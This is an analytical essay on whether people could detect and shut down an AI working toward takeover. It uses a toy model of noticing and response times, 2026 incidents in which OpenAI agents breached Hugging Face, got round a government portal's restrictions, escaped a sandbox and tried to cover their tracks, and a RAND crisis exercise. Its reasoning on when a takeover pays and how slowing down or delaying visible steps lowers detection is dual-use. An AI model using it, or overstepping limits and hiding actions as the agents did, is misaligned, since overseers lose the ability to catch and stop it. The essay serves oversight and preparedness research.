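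The more people depend on an AI system, the surer officials need to be that it is dangerous before they shut it down. Suppose leaving a dangerous system on would do 1,000 units of harm, and shutting it down would do 10 units because few people use it. Shutdown is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real is above 1 per cent. If banks, hospitals and airlines come to depend on the system and a shutdown would do 300 units of harm, the chance has to be above 30 per cent. Officials who thought the danger 20 per cent likely would shut the system down in the first case but not in the second, with the same evidence and the same power to act. A system acting to avoid shutdown could therefore do a good deal to protect itself just by becoming useful.

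Preparation also makes a shutdown less disruptive. Under Lieu's bill, officials would consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Few customers seem ready for this. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79 per cent of whom said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. The company that ran the survey sells security software, so it has an interest in alarming results. The security executive Darren Guccione told ITPro that smaller firms are more exposed because they are more likely to depend on the same few models.

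### Losing the ability to refuse

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne, thinks growing dependence is a more concrete danger than a machine that develops a will of its own. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues developed a similar worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which describes how people could lose control of their future without any AI escaping or attacking them.

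Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, whom they cannot ignore entirely. If AI does this work more cheaply, a firm that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. The changes reinforce one another, because companies that grow rich on AI can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Each step may suit the people who take it, but eventually nobody may be able to reverse the changes.

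This process would gradually weaken the strike, the oldest form of refusal. Workers can close a factory that needs them, but if machines do all but a few of the jobs, the owner can replace the strikers or do without them. Conscripts have stopped governments in the past by refusing to fire on crowds, but armed robots might not refuse.

Pensioners are evidence against the argument, because they do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them. They vote and own property, and the law protects both. People who lose their jobs to AI might keep power over it in the same way, through shares, taxes and elections. AI systems that were loyal to their users could also warn them that they were giving up too much control and help them organise. A slow loss of control leaves time for people to respond politically, as Narayanan hopes.

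Defenders can answer that pensioners depend on institutions staffed by working people, most of whom expect to retire themselves. Nobody knows whether courts and parliaments would protect a whole population whose work no longer mattered. Kulveit has also complained, in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, that many replies only move the hard part of the problem out of sight. For example, an AI loyal to its user would still help a manager replace staff before competitors replaced theirs. The disagreement is largely about whether voters would use their power while governments and companies still needed them.

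## Whether people notice and act in time

Cutting the power, passing a law and going on strike all take time, and people won't start until they see a reason to. If a machine were working towards a position where nobody could stop it, people would have to stop it before it got there, whether or not they knew they had a deadline. Response time is the time between noticing a threat and completing the action that stops it.

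### A model of the race

This model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A machine's plan takes *T* days, after which shutdown cannot stop it. People notice the plan at a steady rate of *h* per day, and then need *R* days to stop the machine. Noticing helps only during the first *T* − *R* days, because after that people have too little time to respond. If *T* is greater than *R*, the plan succeeds with probability exp(−*h*(*T* − *R*)). Otherwise, it always succeeds.

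Suppose the plan takes 30 days and people need 10 to respond, so they must notice it within the first 20 days. With *h* at 0.1, the plan has about a 90.5 per cent chance of going unnoticed on any one day. Its chance of going unnoticed for all 20 days is 0.905²⁰, or 14 per cent. The table compares this case with one in which people notice at a tenth of the rate, and one in which they notice just as quickly but take 25 days to respond.

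| Plan takes (*T*) | Rate of noticing (*h*) | Response takes (*R*) | Plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.1 a day | 10 days | 14% |
| 30 days | 0.01 a day | 10 days | 82% |
| 30 days | 0.1 a day | 25 days | 61% |

Under the earlier decision rule, a machine that valued a takeover five times as highly as compliance would attempt one only if its chance of success was above 20 per cent. It would hold back at 14 per cent, but if people were slower either to notice or to respond, its chance would rise above 20 per cent and it would act.

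By the same formula, people who take 10 days to respond to a 30-day plan have to notice such plans within about 12 days on average to keep the machine's chance of success below 0.2. If a takeover is worth 500 times as much to the machine as compliance, the threshold falls to 0.002, and people have to notice within about three days on average.

The model's least realistic assumption is that the rate of noticing is steady, because a patient planner would leave the most visible steps until last. Suppose the rate is 0.01 a day for the first 20 days and 1 a day for the last 10. If people need 10 days to respond, the plan succeeds 82 per cent of the time, because the obvious signs come too late to help. If they can respond in five days, it succeeds only about half a per cent of the time. With the 10-day response, raising the rate of noticing tenfold during the first 20 days would reduce the plan's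 chance of success only to 14 per cent.

The model also treats *T*, *h* and *R* as fixed, although the machine could affect all three. For example, it might work slowly to attract less attention. If taking 60 days instead of 30 cut the rate of noticing from 0.1 to 0.02, its chance of success would rise from 14 to 37 per cent. If the slower pace only halved the rate to 0.05, its chance would fall to 8 per cent, because people would have more days to notice it.

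The model also leaves out failed shutdowns and false alarms. A company that reacts to every faint signal will catch more real plans, but it will stop a lot of harmless work, and its staff may begin to ignore alerts.

### Three incidents at OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI's agents repeatedly did things nobody had asked them to do, and people took time to find out. On 11 July, agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face and stayed active there for about two and a half days. Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion. On 16 July it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

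OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, it traced the attack to its own agents, and it announced this the next day. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that OpenAI, by its own admission, learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

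OpenAI could have noticed much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a technical report in which the company listed signs, some missed and others not acted on, that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Since a warning that nobody acts on doesn't start the response, the *h* of the model has to mean the rate at which somebody understands a signal and takes responsibility for it.

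An incident in Australia took much longer to come to light. On 18 June an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, 84 days after the event, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

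In the third incident, on 20 September, a model in an OpenAI training run got out of its restricted environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have followed, but it failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

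| Incident | Delay before OpenAI noticed | Delay before people outside OpenAI learned of its part |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 8 days | 10 days |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | 44 to 74 days | 84 days |
| Training run, 20 September | Up to 15 minutes | 5 days |

The first two delays matter a great deal in the model. If a company took an average of eight days to notice a 30-day plan and ten to respond, the plan would have an 8 per cent chance of success. If it took as long as OpenAI did with the Medicare portal, the chance would be between 63 and 76 per cent. One incident is far too few to estimate a rate, but OpenAI's delays in a single summer fell on both sides of the 0.2 threshold.

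### The pauses that followed

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack by pausing training of its most advanced models and moving resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The pause covered two weeks of reinforcement learning, and OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

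Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, points out that the security improvements OpenAI made after July did not prevent the escape of 20 September. On 25 September, OpenAI announced a wider pause, in which it stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and said it expected to pause again.

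The second pause in training ended on 1 October. OpenAI had set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September, five days before OpenAI announced it. Anyone relying on the company's announcements in mid-October would have thought the pause was still in force.

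Both pauses are over. The model that escaped on 20 September will not resume training, and OpenAI planned a new run with improved alignment. The pauses show that a company can stop its own work when it chooses, but they were short, and OpenAI decided when each had achieved its purpose.

### Why these delays are weak evidence about a machine that resists shutdown

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test by looking for answers in its datasets. OpenAI said they had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (Fortune, 2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Nobody has shown that the agents wanted to avoid being switched off, or that they were working towards a point after which people could not stop them. The incidents therefore give some idea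 of *h* and *R* but none of *T*.

An agent trying to pass a test may still hide what it does. TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı*, from Turkey's public broadcaster, reports that the agents tried to cover their tracks. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, also found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw affecting the safeguards on its production systems, but they had not verified the repairs. A machine that planned to resist shutdown would look for weaknesses like this one, so people would probably notice it less often than the summer's delays suggest.

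A record of incidents also leaves out those that nobody has found, which makes people look quicker to notice than they are. Suppose a hundred plans begin on the same day and people have a 1% chance each day of noticing each undiscovered plan, so that discovery takes 100 days on average. After 100 days they will have found about 63 plans, with an average delay of only about 42 days, because the record excludes the 37 or so that will take longer than 100 days to find.

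Outsiders see even less. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports California's allegation that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents of lost control but had told investigators about more than 80. The state does not claim there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested its allegations. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit seemed to single out his company over a problem every major laboratory had identified. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

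People may respond faster in a crisis than they did in these incidents. The main model in the July attack was running with reduced safeguards for testing, and OpenAI has since tightened its controls. Staff might also react faster to a machine endangering lives than to one cheating in a test.

The training run of 20 September is the most useful of the three for estimating *R*, because it shows what can go wrong when a system offers no known resistance. The owner ran the system on its own equipment and had a working alarm, which someone read within minutes. The shutdown still took two and a half hours, and it is unlikely to have been faster if the system had interfered.

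### Rehearsing a crisis

If AI agents were attacking systems all over the world, governments would face a harder decision than OpenAI did. RAND has rehearsed one version of that decision. Smith and colleagues describe four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. The players acted as the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

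The game began with a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks worldwide, and nobody knew who was behind them. The players discussed what to tell the president. The game then jumped forward a week, and the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through the world's computer systems and had begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted.

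The four runs had 50 players. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Analysts filled 12 of the 14 places in the first run and none of the 11 in the last. The officials came from the intelligence agencies and the departments of defence, state, the treasury and commerce, and several were military officers.

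In every run, the players' advice depended on who they thought had attacked. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces to stop China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. A government could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, so blaming the wrong attacker in the first week could ruin the right response a week later.

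The Hugging Face attack shows how long attribution can take even in easy circumstances. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to identify its own agents, even though it was willing to admit responsibility, nobody had died and, as far as is publicly known, neither company suspected a foreign government. RAND's players got the answer after a week because it was written into the scenario.

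The players found measures that made sense whoever was responsible. They could strengthen the defences of military communications and essential services, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures start the response before attribution is complete, which shortens *R* in the model.

The players' sharpest disagreement, in two of the groups, was over what to ask of the public. Some wanted something like civil defence, with citizens destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others answered that people acting on their own could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. Neither group settled the matter, but both agreed that the government needed a clear message.

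Players in every run also doubted that the United States could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale. Private firms own many of the machines, and many of the robots come from abroad. The players didn't know which systems were most at risk or what else would stop working if those systems were turned off. Some thought that each machine would need a physical switch, since an attacker who controlled the software could disable a software switch. The two groups that discussed fitting switches widely raised concerns about security and civil rights.

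By the second turn, every group wanted to strike back at the AI but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulses, which Vermeer, one of the exercise's designers, considers unpromising. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that officials needed to coordinate anything. All four groups wanted a private line to Beijing set up before a crisis. Presidents Trump and Xi made a start in September 2026, when they agreed to share information on the dangers of AI, Condon reported.

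RAND wrote both turns in advance, so the exercise could not test whether any response would have worked. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but RAND had made the case difficult by giving the AI a week's head start and worldwide reach. The exercise is better evidence about how officials behave. They spent much of their limited time asking for information and plans that did not exist.

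### No agreed point at which to act

In a separate RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined what governments and companies would need to have ready. They found gaps at each stage, from noticing a problem to containing it.

Governments, companies and researchers had no common list of warning signs and did not agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control. They relied mostly on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers themselves, with little independent checking. A model might behave differently in a test than in use, and the developers of open models can do little to monitor how other people use them.

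The companies' safety frameworks also differed on when to escalate a problem, and it was unclear when an incident should trigger an emergency response. This gap is serious because staff who are unsure whether they may stop an expensive system will tend to ask someone else, and each question adds to *R*. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write down their escalation procedures and practise them regularly. They also want governments to consider requiring companies to report risks and incidents, and protecting employees who come forward.

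The study appeared in July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face attack, and its diagnosis fits the warning signs that OpenAI missed in 2026. The failed automatic shutdown is a different problem, because OpenAI had a procedure for 20 September and only a realistic drill would have revealed that it didn't work.

People still disagree about what counts as losing control. Hindustan Times reports that a United Nations scientific panel defined it in September as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Stuart Russell told the newspaper's summit in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. Whether the run of 20 September fits the panel's definition depends on how "reliably" is read, because somebody did stop it, but only after the intended method had failed.

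Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk. They recommend more research on containment and better protection for model weights. They also write that ordinary security tools such as firewalls are essential but may not be enough.

### What makes a system hard to unplug

When British officials asked a speaker about unplugging a dangerous AI, the speaker listed six properties that can make any system hard to shut down. Systems can have each property to different degrees, and enough of any one can defeat an attempt to switch the system off. The speaker did not claim the list was complete. In the model, these properties shorten *T*, lower *h* or lengthen *R*.

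- **Rapidity** shortens *T*. If a system gains power fast enough, people cannot react even if they hold the switch. AI that helps to improve AI might do this. The speaker saw no real remedy except to anticipate the danger and build cautiously, and considered faster shutdown a minor help. That seems too pessimistic for a plan that takes only a little longer than the response, since cutting a few days from *R* could then stop it.
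- **Imperceptibility** lowers *h*. People may miss a system's growing power, or see its power and miss its harmful aims. Early warning can make up for a slow response, as with a meteorite that astronomers spot years ahead. A quick response can also make up for a lack of warning, as when somebody escapes a flash flood. Because good behaviour cannot prove a system safe, the speaker wanted better ways to understand what happens inside it.
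- **Robustness** lengthens *R*. Software engineers try to remove every single point of failure, so that a service keeps running if somebody pulls the plug on one machine. Anyone who wants to stop it then has to find all the parts and disable each of them.
- **Dependence** lengthens *R* because people resist losing what they rely on, which raises the question of who the "we" is in "can we just unplug it?"
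- **Defence** lengthens *R* or makes shutdown impossible. It includes weapons, hacking and propaganda, but also laws and customs that protect a system.
- **Expansion** by copying or growth lengthens *R*, since people have more to remove, and it may shorten *T* as well. Growth that multiplies is easy to overlook at first and then seems sudden. Licensing and monitoring computing power might slow it, but the speaker thought these would probably come too late once a system was copying itself freely.

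A company has commercial reasons to give its product three of these properties, because customers want a fast service that doesn't fail and the company gains when they come to rely on it. Its interest in the other three is more mixed, but it might still produce them by mistake or because it doesn't understand its own models. A system could therefore become hard to switch off without planning to, which weakens the objection that present machines show no wish to survive.

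The speaker expected dependence to cause trouble first, and thought that emotional attachment to AI companions might matter as much as money. A reader suggested how this dependence could help a machine that did plan. People would first come to rely on many limited systems, until they would not consider unplugging them even if they agreed that the risk of extinction was 1 per cent. A more general AI would then take over the roles of these systems, and could wait for a war or a pandemic before using its position.

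### Three systems compared

The effect of these properties is easiest to see by comparing three equally skilled systems. The first runs in a single building that its owner controls. The second has spread to computers belonging to thousands of strangers. The third runs openly, with its owners' approval, and banks, hospitals and power companies depend on it.

| Feature | Single site | Spread across many hosts | The economy depends on it |
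|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The owner can record everything, if someone reads the records | Victims may notice before the owner does, and some copies may stay hidden | Everyone knows where it is, but harmful decisions look like ordinary ones |
| Speed of response | Minutes to hours | Days to months, while copies multiply | Months or years, to build a replacement |
| Physical reliance | One building's power and chips | Power and chips in many places, none of them essential | Power, chips and human maintenance, which may in turn rely on it |
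| Coordination | One owner | Many owners and governments, including rivals | One order may be enough, but many groups will oppose it |
| Cost of responding | The owner's lost work | Damage to strangers' computers, perhaps an internet shutdown | Interrupted pay, treatment and power |
| Reversibility of a mistaken shutdown | The owner restarts it | Hosts restart their machines, but some may have lost data | Services can return, but some of the harm cannot be undone |

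Having one owner doesn't by itself make a single-site system safe. OpenAI owned the computers its agents were running on in July, and still took days to see what the agents had done. But once the owner understands the problem, it can act alone, and it can reverse a mistaken shutdown the next day. It can therefore reasonably shut the system down on weak evidence, which shortens *R* further.

When the system is on many hosts, the same caution instead favors acting early. People lose little by disconnecting one suspicious computer, but they may lose a great deal by waiting, because copies that have spread are hard to recall. However, each owner sees only a small part of the problem. A hospital that finds a strange program has no way of knowing whether it is the only one affected, and may treat the program as an ordinary virus. Shared reporting would help these owners most, since one hospital's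 discovery could then start the response everywhere.

An AI system that the economy depends on may be the easiest to find and the hardest to stop. Its owner might be able to switch it off in an hour, but officials would hesitate for much longer, as in the earlier example of banks and airlines. The system does not need to hide its computers, copy itself or resist. It also depends most on people physically, because they repair its power stations and deliver its chips. But that gives people leverage only while they can manage without its services for longer than it can manage without their work.

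To compare the systems in the model, again only as a rough illustration, suppose each has a plan that takes 30 days and people notice at a rate of 0.1 a day. They need one day to stop the single-site system, 20 days to stop the one on many hosts and 60 days to stop the one the economy depends on.

| System | Response takes | Plan succeeds | If people notice twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single site | 1 day | 6% | 0.3% |
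| Many hosts | 20 days | 37% | 14% |
| Economy depends on it | 60 days | 100% | 100% |

Noticing twice as fast would keep the system on many hosts below the 0.2 threshold, but would not help with the system that the economy depends on. If hospitals and banks had tested backups that cut the response from 60 days to 15, that second system's plan would succeed 22 per cent of the time, and also noticing twice as fast would cut this to 5 per cent. Hospitals and banks would have to pay for the backups before anyone noticed a problem, while the system still seemed harmless.
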